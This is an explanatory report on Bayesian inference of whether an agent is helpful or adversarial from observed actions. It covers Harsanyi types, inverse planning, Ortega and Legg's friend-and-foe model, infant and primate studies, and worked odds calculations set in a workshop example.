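# Inferring whether an agent is helpful or adversarial from its observed actions

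## What does it mean for an agent to have a hidden helpful or adversarial type?

An observer deciding how far to rely on a person, animal or machine can see what it does but not what it is trying to achieve. To infer whether such an agent is helpful or adversarial, game theorists and AI researchers usually suppose that it has a hidden property, its *type*, which makes some actions more probable and others less. A record of the agent's actions is therefore evidence about its type.

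In this report's running example, someone is repairing a machine while a partner stands at the tool bench. In each round, the person at the machine asks for a tool, and the partner either hands it over or does not. The *predictor* watches the partner and estimates its type or its next action. The predictor could be the person doing the repair or a computer program following the work. After ten rounds, it has seen the partner hand over eight of the ten tools requested. It then estimates whether the partner is helpful or adversarial and whether the partner will hand over the tool in round eleven.

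### Types, policies and beliefs

An *action* is what the agent does in one round, and the *history* is the sequence of situations and actions so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the agent's type determines which policy it follows. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a black-box program that takes the history as input and outputs a probability for each possible next action. The program can work in any way, so a type may include learning, or continued retaliation for something that happened in round three.

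Under this definition, a helpful partner has a policy that makes helping probable, but it will still sometimes fail to help, for example by misplacing a wrench. An adversarial agent acts to lower the payoff of the observer or the team, though it may still hand over most of the tools.

The simplest type is a *helpfulness flag*, a hidden variable with two values, helpful and adversarial. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) use this flag for teams of learning agents in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. Each agent gets a 0 (cooperative) or a 1 (adversarial) at the start of an episode, and an adversary's policy chooses the actions of any agent with a 1 until the episode ends. Teammates can't see the flags, so they have to form beliefs about them from what they observe.

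Those beliefs are probabilities. The *prior* is the probability that the predictor gives to a type before taking an action into account, the *likelihood* is the probability of that action if the agent has that type, and the *posterior* is the probability of the type afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(type | action) = P(action | type) × P(type) / P(action)

Suppose the predictor thinks one partner in ten is adversarial, and expects a helpful partner to fail in 10% of rounds and an adversarial one in 60%. Its partner then fails to deliver the hammer. The probability that a partner is adversarial and fails is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the probability that a partner is helpful and fails is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability that this partner is adversarial is therefore 0.06 / 0.15, or 40%, up from 10% before the failure, so the partner is still more likely to be helpful. This result depends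 on the two failure rates and on the assumption that there are only two kinds of partner.

### Harsanyi's lottery

The economist John Harsanyi introduced types to deal with an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) considers games in which the players do not know one another's payoffs, such as a price war between two firms that don't know each other's costs. The price the first firm should charge depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, what it believes the second believes about the first firm's costs, what it believes the second believes about that belief, and so on. The same problem arises in the workshop. A partner who suspects that the predictor distrusts it may behave differently from one who does not, so the predictor has to guess at the partner's suspicions, and the partner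 has to guess at the predictor's guesses.

Harsanyi avoided an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs by adding an imaginary step before the game. A lottery draws each player from a population of possible players, and the draw determines the player's type, meaning everything private about it: payoffs, resources, and what it knows or believes about the others. Each player learns only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery. A player's beliefs, including those about others' beliefs, then follow from one probability distribution and the player's own type. Uncertainty about a player's aims becomes uncertainty about the result of a chance event, which game theory already had methods to handle.

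The lottery is a fiction that supplies the prior, and it rests on the questionable assumption that the players all know the true odds. Albrecht and colleagues report, from a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that the early controversy over Harsanyi's idea centred on this assumption. Harsanyi himself extended the theory to players whose probability distributions are mutually inconsistent. Albrecht and colleagues go further and let their agent start without knowing either the possible types or the distribution, so it has to guess a set of types and work with that. A predictor in a workshop is normally in the same position, because no one has told it what share of partners are saboteurs.

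### Why infer a type and not just count?

The predictor could ignore types and just count past actions. Eight of the ten tools arrived, so it would give the next one about an 80% chance of arriving. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace this approach to "fictitious play", a 1951 method in which each player models the other by the frequencies of its past moves. Counting is reasonable as long as the next round resembles the first ten.

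But suppose that in round eleven the predictor is up a ladder and asks the partner to hold it steady. The partner has never held a ladder before, so the predictor has no past cases to count. A type still gives a prediction because it is a complete rule that assigns probabilities to actions even in situations that have not yet come up. Albrecht and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons for using types. The psychologist Michael Tomasello makes the same point about animals in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022). He argues that to predict what others will do in a novel situation, one needs to know their goal as well as what they see and know.

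Types can also save time. Albrecht and Stone point out that learning someone's policy from scratch takes many observations, whereas picking the best match from a short list may take only a few. *ReCollab* (2025) uses this approach in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. A language model sorts the teammate into one of several types based on the history so far, and the controlled agent then plays the policy that best suits that type.

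An estimate of a partner's hidden trait can be useful in tasks other than the one in which it was formed. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a robot and a simulated human who tidy an apartment together. The human lacks some of 20 abilities, such as placing objects in the bedroom, and the robot does not know which. After each task, the robot samples possible sets of abilities, simulates how both would have behaved under each, and keeps the sets that produce behavior close to what it observed. It uses the resulting estimate to plan the next task, which is different. Within five tasks, the estimate was almost free of error. The human at first had to correct roughly 75% of the robot's actions, but this share fell below 30% when the human was fairly able and below 5% when the human was very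 limited. An ability is not an intention, but the same reasoning applies to both. The estimate explains the partner's earlier actions, so it remains useful even where those actions cannot recur.

A predictor's conclusions about an agent depend on which types it considers. Albrecht and Stone say that beliefs can settle quickly on the right type if the predictor considers that type or something sufficiently like it. A predictor that considers only "helpful" and "adversarial" will place every agent somewhere between the two, even if neither description fits.

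### Four agents that look alike

The hammer is still on the bench. At least four kinds of partner could have left it there:

- An adversarial partner wants the repair to fail and holds the hammer back for that reason.
- A self-interested partner has a use for the hammer, and does not weigh what the delay costs anyone else.
- An indifferent partner gains nothing by keeping it. It simply takes no interest in the request and is busy with something unconnected.
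- A well-meaning but incompetent partner is trying to help, but picked up the wrong tool, or cannot lift this one.

One missing hammer is not enough to distinguish these four kinds of agent. If each would fail to deliver it in about six rounds out of ten, Bayes' rule multiplies all four probabilities by the same number after the failure. All four become more likely relative to the competent helper, but the ratios among the four stay the same. A predictor that gave incompetence three times the probability of malice before the failure should do the same afterwards.

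Researchers often assume an agent's type instead of inferring it, and some make opposite assumptions. Li and colleagues give the same flag value to a robot with a hardware fault and a robot under an attacker's control. That suits their aim of building a team that can withstand the worst case, but the flag can't distinguish a faulty robot that means well from a hostile one. Tisnikar and colleagues assume that the partner shares the goal, so they treat an unfinished task as evidence of inability. Their method would presumably mistake a saboteur for a partner who lacks the ability. It can also misjudge a partner who does share the goal but does the task in an unexpected way. Many different plans work equally well in the game Overcooked, and comparing each of 15 human players with a single simulated plan proved unreliable. The estimates improved substantially when the researchers considered a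 range of plausible plans for each set of abilities.

Partners who simply have different goals get less attention than helpful or adversarial ones. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, observe that research on ad hoc teamwork, the study of agents that must cooperate with strangers without prior arrangement, nearly always gives all agents the same reward. In one of their test environments, agents gather fruit, some of which takes two agents to pick, and one agent may want apples while the other wants oranges. An agent that walks past an apple because it wants oranges is neither hostile nor incompetent. Its partner should look for work where their goals overlap and otherwise carry on alone.

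Harsanyi also treated an action that a player *cannot* take as equivalent to one that the player would never choose because its payoff is so low. This is harmless for a single request, since the sledgehammer stays on the bench either way. But the difference matters for the next request, because a partner who is too weak to lift the sledgehammer will still pass the screwdriver, while one who wants the repair to fail may not.

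Some animals respond to part of this distinction. Tomasello describes an experiment by Josep Call and colleagues in which a person fed a chimpanzee through a glass panel but on some trials failed to hand over the food. In some of these trials the person was unwilling to give the food, and stared at it, ate it, or teased the ape with it. In matched trials the person was unable to give it and, for instance, dropped it on the way or tried to push it through a hole that was too small. The chimpanzees showed frustration or impatience when the person was unwilling and were patient when the person was unable, although the actions within each group looked quite different. Tomasello concludes that the apes understood the goal behind the actions.

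A later study points to a simpler explanation, at least for monkeys. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, tested fifteen Tonkean macaques with an experimenter who moved her hand back and forth five times between herself and a feeding hole. She was either unwilling (she held a raisin and kept it from the monkey), unable (she held a raisin but a shutter blocked the hole) or distracted (she was occupied with a pebble). The monkeys received no food in any condition. They spent about 35% of the time grasping at her hand when she was unwilling, 14% when she was unable and 6% when she was distracted, and they begged most when she was distracted. Canteloup and Meunier (2019), in *Correction*, redid the statistics after learning of errors. The differences in grasping and begging held up, but the abstract no longer included claims about threats and frustration. However, only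 the unwilling condition had both a raisin in the hand and an open hole, so a monkey that merely reached for food within reach would have produced the same pattern of grasping. Because the hand movements were nearly identical, much of what the macaques used to tell the conditions apart must have come from the surroundings.

This suggests that the predictor should deal with the hammer by looking at how the partner's behavior changes when the situation changes. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, by Felix Warneken and colleagues, describes an experiment built on that principle. They tested 36 chimpanzees and 36 children aged 18 months, placing an object within the subject's reach but out of a person's. They varied whether the person reached for the object and whether the person offered a reward for it. A subject that cares about the person's goal should hand the object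 over more often when the person is reaching, and a subject that cares about its own gain should do so more often when there is a reward.

The same variations would help tell the partners apart in the workshop. If the repair becomes urgent, a helpful partner should try harder and an adversarial one has more reason to hold back, while urgency alone gives a self-interested or indifferent partner no reason to change. Payment should especially motivate the self-interested partner. Putting the hammer within easy reach should prevent many of the failures caused by incompetence but none of those caused by malice. This approach takes several rounds and assumes that the partner is not managing the impression it makes.

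### From a flag to a scale

Three of the four agents differ in how much they care about the predictor's payoff. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, the economist David Levine (1998) gave each player a private number between −1 and 1, the weight the player puts on another's payoff compared with its own. A negative weight makes the player spiteful, zero makes it selfish, and a positive weight makes it altruistic. As in Harsanyi's lottery, the players know how these weights vary in the population but don't know the other player's weight.

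Levine estimated the weights from laboratory games played for small sums, chiefly the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. One set of values that fitted the data had 20% of people at −0.9, 52% at −0.22 and 28% at 0.29, so a large majority were at least slightly spiteful and nobody was at zero. This surprising result may not carry over from anonymous bargaining to a workshop. Fixed weights also could not explain the results by themselves, because people refused offers often enough to seem quite spiteful but made demands too modest for people that spiteful. To fit both facts, Levine had to let the weight shift with what a player believes about the other's type, so that people are kinder to those they think are kind. A partner who withholds the hammer may therefore be responding to the predictor's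 own reputation.

A scale is not always worth the extra complexity. In a study of social preferences, the economist Ernst Fehr and his colleagues found that a model with only three types predicted people's new choices nearly as well as a separate estimate for each individual. Two values may well be too few, but that doesn't mean the predictor needs a continuum. The scale also leaves out ability. No weight on the predictor's payoff, however high, describes a partner who badly wants to hand over the hammer but drops it. To describe that partner, the type needs a second component for what the agent is able to do.

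## How does an agent's type shape what it does?

Bayes' rule needs a probability for each action under each type. In the hammer example, the predictor assumed that a helpful partner fails in 10% of rounds and an adversarial one in 60%. Researchers have instead derived such probabilities in two ways, either by working out which actions would serve the agent's aim or by starting from how the agent responds to the observer's own habits.

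### From goals to actions

*Inverse planning* means inferring an agent's goals by asking which goals would make its actions sensible. For each goal it considers, the predictor works out how well each available action would serve that goal and gives the better actions higher probabilities. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the probabilities of the observed actions into beliefs about the goals.

In 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, extended this method to agents that want to help or hinder someone else. In their model, the reward of such an agent is:

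reward = ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (cost of the action)

The weight ρ (rho) is positive for a helper, whose reward rises with the other agent's, and negative for a hinderer, whose reward falls as the other's rises. Its size measures how much the agent cares about the other's reward compared with its own effort. Levine's weight on another player's payoff is similar, but his players also care about their own money, whereas an agent with a social goal in this model cares only about the other agent's reward and its own effort.

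The agent then chooses approximately rationally:

P(action) ∝ exp(k × V(action))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and V is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and plans well afterwards. The parameter k sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At k = 0 it chooses at random, and when k is large it almost never makes a mistake. Ullman and colleagues set k to 2 and subtracted 1 from an agent's reward for each move and 0.1 for staying where it was.

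With these values, the model gives probabilities for the workshop. Suppose that having the hammer is worth 1 to the person at the machine and that nothing after this round matters. For a helper with ρ = 2, bringing the hammer is worth 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and staying put is worth −0.1. The difference is 1.1, so bringing it is exp(2 × 1.1), or about nine times, as probable as staying put. The helper therefore brings the hammer 90% of the time. The same calculation covers a partner who could walk over and take away a hammer that the person already has:

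| Partner's weight ρ | Brings a missing hammer | Takes away a hammer in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (helper) | 90% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no interest) | 14% | 14% |
| −2 (hinderer) | 0.3% | 90% |

Harm that takes effort is much better evidence of hostility than harm through inaction. When a partner leaves the hammer on the bench, the predictor can barely tell hostility from lack of interest, because the hinderer does this 99.7% of the time and the uninterested partner 86% of the time, a ratio of only about 1.2. The hinderer is more than six times as likely as the uninterested partner to take the hammer away, because doing so takes effort that the uninterested partner has no reason to make.

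The table also casts doubt on the adversary assumed earlier, who still delivered 40% of the tools. A hinderer with ρ = −2 would bring the hammer less than once in 300 rounds. An adversary that helps more often than that must have another reason to help, such as keeping the predictor's trust, and this reward formula has no term for such a reason.

### Testing the model on adults

Ullman and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of 20 adults who watched two animated agents, Small and Large, move around a maze with a flower and a tree. Small was trying to reach either the flower or the tree, but about 40% of its moves failed. Large never failed, and it could push Small around. In half of the 24 scenarios, it could also push a boulder. Large's goal was to reach the flower, reach the tree, help Small or hinder Small.

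Each video ran for 16 frames. The researchers also cut each one off at three earlier points, which gave 96 clips in all. After each clip, the adults chose a goal for Large and rated their confidence. Neither the adults nor the model had information about Small's goal, so the model had to consider every combination of goals for the two agents and add up the probabilities.

The rival model used no goals or plans. It had ten surface cues, such as how far Large had just moved, how close it was to Small, and whether it was getting closer to the flower. The researchers fitted the weights of these cues to the adults' own average answers, which gave this model a considerable advantage. The correlations with the adults' judgments were as follows:

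| Judgment about Large | Inverse planning | Surface cues |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping as against hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| All four goals, after the full video | 0.97 | 0.77 |

Surface cues were slightly better than inverse planning for recognizing that Large wanted an object, since an agent that wants the tree moves toward it. They were equally good for recognizing that Large had some social goal. They failed mainly at telling help from hindrance. Large could help by pushing Small along, clearing a boulder or stepping aside, and these actions look nothing alike. But pushing a boulder out of Small's way looks much like pushing it into Small's way.

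In one scenario, Large passed over both the flower and the tree, so at first it might have wanted either of them. Then it took a single step that blocked Small's route. This step was strong evidence of hindering for the adults and under the inverse-planning model, but the cue model still did not clearly favor helping or hindering eight frames later. The cue model also transferred poorly. When the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation with the adults' judgments fell to 0.42. When they did the reverse, the correlation was 0.36.

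These figures measure how well the model matches people's judgments, not how often those judgments are right. The researchers also chose the ranges of several of the inverse-planning model's parameters to suit the videos, which helped it somewhat. But that probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the gap between the models on helping and hindering is so wide.

The model's judgment differed from the adults' on one early clip. Small was already next to the room with the flower when Large came up from below, pushed Small one step closer and went off to the tree. The adults thought Large was helping. In the model, the push was not evidence of help, because Small would probably have arrived anyway and a helper could have saved itself the effort. People seem to give credit for unnecessary help. Ullman and colleagues note that people also help with goals they think are hopeless, and a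 formula that rewards only the other agent's expected success can't explain this. A predictor using this formula could therefore underrate a partner who is helpful but inefficient.

The method also works for more than two agents. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) used it to infer who was on whose side among three hunters. A hunter could catch a hare alone for 1 point, or join at least one other hunter to corner a stag and share 20. Each hypothesis was now a possible set of teams, with the members of a team planning together to maximize their total reward. The model's judgments closely followed those of 37 people across nine scenes, and a single move often revealed the teams. In one scene, people recognized cooperation sooner than the model inferred it, perhaps because they expected it from the start. Giving cooperative teams a higher prior brought the model closer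 to the human answers. The model could not easily represent an agent that punishes or dislikes another, so it is better suited to agents that compete for reward than to agents that act out of spite.

### Do infants recognize helpers?

Research on infants partly inspired the work of Ullman and colleagues. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed 6- and 10-month-olds a puppet that tried and failed to climb a steep hill. A helper pushed it up the hill and a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, infants in both age groups mostly reached for the helper. If infants recognize helping before they can speak, the inference may need much less experience and deliberate thought than the mathematics suggests.

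Critics raised the argument about surface cues here too. In the original show, the climber bounced when it reached the top, and critics found evidence that infants simply liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the bouncing against a social cue and concluded that infants' preferences depended on whether the climber gazed toward its goal. An infant who relies on the gaze is using information about what the climber wants, as inverse planning requires.

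Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing infants' preference for helpers. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone used animated videos and took detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and kept 567 for the analysis. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control version that replaced the climber with an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

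This is strong evidence against a sizable preference in the hill experiment, at least with these videos. A member of the project wrote in the blog post *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) that the original result may have been a false positive, but that the videos may also have been unsuitable, for instance because they were too fast. Testing hundreds of infants on the same videos can't distinguish these explanations. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested 141 infants over three experiments with a different story, in which one puppet drops a ball and another either returns it or takes it away. The infants looked more at the puppet that always returned the ball. The preference became unreliable when one act in five was out of character, and it disappeared when that act came first. So even if infants do judge helpers, they appear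 to have trouble judging partners who behave inconsistently, as real ones do.

Infants may also infer from an act of helping that the helper cares about that recipient, rather than that it is helpful in general. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, showed 14- and 15-month-olds one character that helped another up a hill and a third that pushed it back down. In a new scene, a wall blocked the same recipient's path. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, and they looked for 20.9 seconds when the former hinderer removed the wall, compared with 17.2 seconds when the former helper did. With an unfamiliar recipient, the times were almost equal, at 19.4 and 19.6 seconds. The infants seem to have expected the former helper to help again only when the recipient was the same.

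The evidence is mixed. Infants in another of the experiments did not expect a helper to choose its old partner over a new one, and Woo and colleagues cite studies in which infants carried their expectations over to new recipients. The possibility still matters for the formula because the weight ρ applies to one agent's concern for another, and an agent may have a different weight for each person it deals with. For example, a partner who hands every tool to the foreman may not do the same for the apprentice.

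### Friends and foes that react to the observer

Inverse planning suits a bystander who watches two other agents. An observer who takes part in the interaction can also see whether its own habits affect how the other side behaves. In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, Ortega and Legg (2018) define friends and foes by how the other side (a person, a program or a whole environment) reacts to the observer's *private strategy*, the probabilities with which the observer picks its actions. The other side can learn this strategy only through experience or some kind of spying. An indifferent environment keeps to its usual behavior, a friend shifts its behavior in the observer's favor, and a foe shifts it against the observer.

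Suppose the predictor keeps its tools in two drawers and always opens the left one first. A friendly partner tends to put the next tool in the left drawer, and a hostile one tends to put it in the right. An indifferent partner puts it wherever it usually does.

Ortega and Legg express this in a single objective for both sides:

J = E[U(X, Z)] − (1/α) KL(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) − (1/β) KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

X is the observer's action and Z is the other side's. U is the observer's payoff, and E[U] is its average. Q describes each side's habits before it reacts to the other, and P describes how it acts afterward. The KL divergence between P and Q is the average evidence, in log units, that one action gives against the hypothesis that a side is still following its habits. Here it serves as the penalty for departing from habit. The numbers α and β set how easily the observer and the other side, respectively,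 can depart from their habits.

The observer tries to make J as large as possible. The other side does the same if β is positive and tries to make J as small as possible if β is negative. For any given strategy of the observer, the other side's best response is:

P(z) ∝ Q(z) exp(βU(z))

U(z) is the observer's average payoff when the other side does z. The other side starts with its habits and adjusts the probability of each action according to how good that action is for the observer. The sign of β represents the other side's attitude. A positive β makes actions that benefit the observer more probable, a negative β makes them less probable, and β = 0 leaves the habits unchanged.

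The size of β determines the strength of the reaction. Ortega and Legg illustrate this with an environment that chooses the correct labels for 25 data points after the observer has chosen a rule for classifying them. At β = −0.1, the environment mostly shifted labels near the rule's boundary. At β = −1, it reversed the labels, so the rule was wrong almost everywhere. An observer able to react did much better by slightly randomizing its choice of rule.

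### A two-armed bandit

A *two-armed bandit* is a slot machine with two levers, or arms. In the version that Ortega and Legg use, the machine secretly places a single reward of 1 behind one arm each round, and the observer gets it by pulling that arm. The machine's habit is Q = (0.4, 0.6), meaning that it places the reward behind arm 1 in 40% of rounds and arm 2 in 60%.

If the observer always pulls arm 1, its payoff is 1 when the reward is there and 0 when it is behind arm 2. The response formula multiplies 0.4 by exp(β) and 0.6 by exp(0), which is 1. The probability that the reward is behind arm 1 is therefore:

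0.4 exp(β) / (0.4 exp(β) + 0.6)

For β = −1 this is 0.147 / 0.747, or about 0.20. The hostile machine still sometimes puts the reward behind arm 1 because it minimizes the observer's payoff plus the KL divergence from its habit. That total is 0.40 if the machine keeps to its habit and 0.51 if it always puts the reward behind arm 2. It reaches its minimum of 0.29 when the machine puts the reward behind arm 1 with probability 0.20.

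The formula gives these average payoffs:

| Observer's strategy | β = 1 | β = 0 | β = −1 | β = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull arm 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Always pull arm 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Flip a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An observer who chooses an arm by flipping a coin finds the reward half the time, whichever arm hides it, so both placements have a U(z) of 0.5. Multiplying 0.4 and 0.6 by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged, so friendly and adversarial machines both place the reward according to habit. The observer therefore learns nothing about the machine's attitude, even after a thousand rounds of seeing where the reward was.

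### The observer's own behavior as a test

Some behavior by the observer thus makes it impossible to tell whether the machine is friendly. The more predictable the observer is, the more it can learn from its record. If it pulls arm 1 with probability p, the machine's attitude shifts the log odds of finding the reward there by β(2p − 1). This shift is largest when the observer always pulls the same arm, half as large when it pulls arm 1 three times in four, and zero when it flips a coin to choose.

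However, an observer who always pulls the same arm may be unable to tell a hostile machine from an indifferent one. If arm 1 pays off 20% of the time, the machine may be hostile with the habit (0.4, 0.6), or it may be indifferent and put the reward behind arm 1 only 20% of the time. The observer can distinguish the two cases by pulling each arm for a while. An indifferent machine's two payoff rates add up to 1, because the reward is always behind one arm or the other and its placement doesn't depend on which arm the observer pulls. The sum is only about 0.55 for β = −1 and about 1.45 for β = 1. This comparison works without any prior knowledge of the machine's habits.

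Ortega and Legg make a similar comparison between two strategies. One picks an arm by coin flip in each of 1,000 rounds, and the other pulls arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500. The coin-flip strategy earns 0.5 on average from every machine. By the response formula, the fixed sequence should earn about 0.72 from the friendly machine, 0.50 from the indifferent one, and 0.28 and 0.13 from the two hostile ones. Since both strategies pull each arm about equally often, the difference must come from how the machine reacts to each strategy.

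They also state this as a general test. Once the observer's action is known, also knowing its private strategy should not help predict what an indifferent environment does. If it does help, the environment must have some information about the strategy. This shows only that the environment reacts. It is a friend if the reaction raises the observer's payoff and a foe if the reaction lowers it.

In the workshop, the predictor could open the left drawer first for one week and the right drawer first the next. If the tool is usually in the other drawer both weeks, the partner is probably working against the predictor. If the predictor opens a drawer at random, it won't learn whether the partner is working against it.

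The test is risky because a foe can exploit the same behavior that reveals it. Compared with flipping a coin, an observer who always pulls arm 2 loses 0.14 per round against the machine with β = −1 and 0.33 against the one with β = −2, but gains 0.30 per round with a friendly machine. Randomizing is safe, but an observer who does it from the start may never discover that the machine is friendly.

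An observer that fails to recognize a friend can also miss the best option. In another experiment, Ortega and Legg gave the observer four arms whose payoffs varied by different amounts. The arm with the highest average payoff also varied least, and against an indifferent machine the observer should nearly always choose it. As the machine became friendlier, the best choice moved to arms with more variable payoffs, because a friend can improve those more easily.

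Learning β from a series of rounds requires further assumptions, such as that the attitude stays the same, because Ortega and Legg define attitudes for a single round. A drawer may also be empty in the second week because the workshop is running out of tools. Returning to the first habit for a third week would help rule that out. A partner that realizes the predictor is testing it may behave well until the test is over.

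### What each account counts as adversarial

In a single round, inverse planning gives the same probabilities as Ortega and Legg's response formula if Q is what an agent with ρ = 0 would do and β equals k × ρ. The helper in the workshop had k = 2 and ρ = 2, so its β is 4. An uninterested partner brings the hammer 14% of the time, and multiplying the odds of that by exp(4) gives the helper's 90%. β therefore combines how much an agent cares with how reliably it acts on what it cares about. A β close to zero may belong to a partner with no interest in the predictor or to a hostile one who acts too unreliably to do much harm.

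The two approaches differ more over motives. Suppose a colleague in the same workshop needs the hammer for a different job and has learned to get to the left drawer before the predictor does. This colleague is a foe by Ortega and Legg's definition, because the colleague reacts to the predictor's strategy in a way that lowers the predictor's payoff. Under inverse planning, the colleague's goal can instead be just to have the hammer, as Large might just want the flower. The motive doesn't affect which drawer the predictor should choose, but it matters if the predictor can buy a second hammer, which would satisfy the colleague but not a saboteur.

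A partner who secretly breaks the tools presents the opposite problem. Broken tools harm the predictor whichever drawer it opens, so the partner doesn't need to know the predictor's strategy, and the predictor can't expose the sabotage by changing drawers. β can reflect the hostility only if the predictor already knows how often tools break around an indifferent partner. The predictor can recognize the saboteur more directly through inverse planning, especially if breaking the tools takes effort and brings no other benefit.

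Honest mistakes can make a helpful agent look adversarial under either method. A partner who wants to help, but is wrong about which drawer the predictor opens first, will keep putting the tools in the wrong one and will appear to have a negative β. Ullman and colleagues assume that agents know their surroundings correctly, so their model could also misclassify this partner as a hinderer. Inverse planning can account for such mistakes by inferring the agent's beliefs along with its goals. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this by proposing a set of hidden variables for each question and adjusting the set as needed. A predictor that also infers beliefs has a reason to tell the partner which drawer it opens first and see whether the tools start to turn up there.

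## How does a predictor update its belief as actions come in?

Once the predictor has a probability for each action under each type, it can apply Bayes' rule after every round. The posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next.

### Updating the odds

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. The odds that a partner is adversarial are the probability that it is adversarial divided by the probability that it is helpful, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Writing out Bayes' rule for each type and dividing one equation by the other cancels P(action) and leaves:

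new odds = old odds × P(action | adversarial) / P(action | helpful)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the action is under one type than under the other.

Suppose that a helpful partner assists in 90% of rounds and an adversarial one in 60%. This adversary is more careful than the one in the hammer example, who delivered only 40% of the tools. A refusal, meaning any failure to assist, has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and an assist has one of 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3. Each refusal therefore multiplies the odds by 4, and each assist multiplies them by 2/3. With a prior of 10%, five rounds might go like this:

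| Round | Partner's action | Odds | P(adversarial) | P(assists next time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.111 | 10.0% | 87.0% |
| 1 | assists | 0.074 | 6.9% | 87.9% |
| 2 | assists | 0.049 | 4.7% | 88.6% |
| 3 | refuses | 0.198 | 16.5% | 85.1% |
| 4 | assists | 0.132 | 11.6% | 86.5% |
| 5 | refuses | 0.527 | 34.5% | 79.6% |

It takes between three and four assists to cancel one refusal. So if a partner refuses about 23% of the time, the predictor's belief stays close to where it started, however long it watches. The partner who handed over eight of the ten tools refused 20% of the time, slightly below that rate, and the predictor ends up giving it a 6.5% chance of being adversarial.

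The order of the actions doesn't affect the final probability, because each type's chance of assisting in the example is the same in every round, whatever happened before. If both refusals had come first, the probability would have risen to 64% after two rounds and then fallen to the same 34.5%.

Refusals often come in clusters. If the partner can't find the hammer on Monday morning, it probably won't find it that afternoon either, whatever its type. The afternoon's refusal is then nearly as probable for a helpful partner as for an adversarial one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A predictor that multiplied the odds by 4 again would count the same evidence twice. The formula still works if each type's probabilities are conditioned on the earlier actions.

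### Predicting the next action

The last column of the table is an average of what the two types would do, weighted by how probable each type is:

P(next action) = P(helpful) × P(next action | helpful) + P(adversarial) × P(next action | adversarial)

After round five, this gives 0.655 × 0.9 + 0.345 × 0.6, or 79.6%. The predictor doesn't have to decide which type the partner is before predicting, and it would lose information if it did. If it assumed the more probable type, it would predict 90% after every round in the table, and the two refusals wouldn't change its prediction.

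The weighted average gives the partner who delivered eight tools out of ten an 88% chance of assisting in round eleven, compared with 80% from simple counting. The prediction is higher because the predictor assumes that a partner assists either 90% or 60% of the time and gives much more weight to 90%. Because it allows only these two rates, its predictions always stay between 60% and 90%, even if the partner refuses a hundred times in a row.

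These predictions can guide the predictor's own actions. Suppose that getting a tool from the partner is worth 1, a refusal is worth −2 because of the lost time, and fetching the tool oneself is worth 0.3. After round five, asking is worth 0.796 × 1 − 0.204 × 2, or about 0.39 on average, so the predictor should ask. If the partner then refuses again, the probability that it is adversarial rises to 68%, the chance of an assist falls to 70%, and asking is worth only about 0.09, so the predictor should fetch its own tools. But then it also stops learning about the partner, a loss this calculation leaves out.

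### How fast does the evidence add up?

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, each refusal adds 1.39 to the log odds, and each assist subtracts 0.41. If the partner really is adversarial, the average gain per action is:

0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.31

This average evidence against the wrong type is the KL divergence of the adversarial policy from the helpful one. If the partner is helpful, the average evidence against it being adversarial is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. This differs from the figure for an adversarial partner because an adversary refuses more often, and a refusal is the most informative action.

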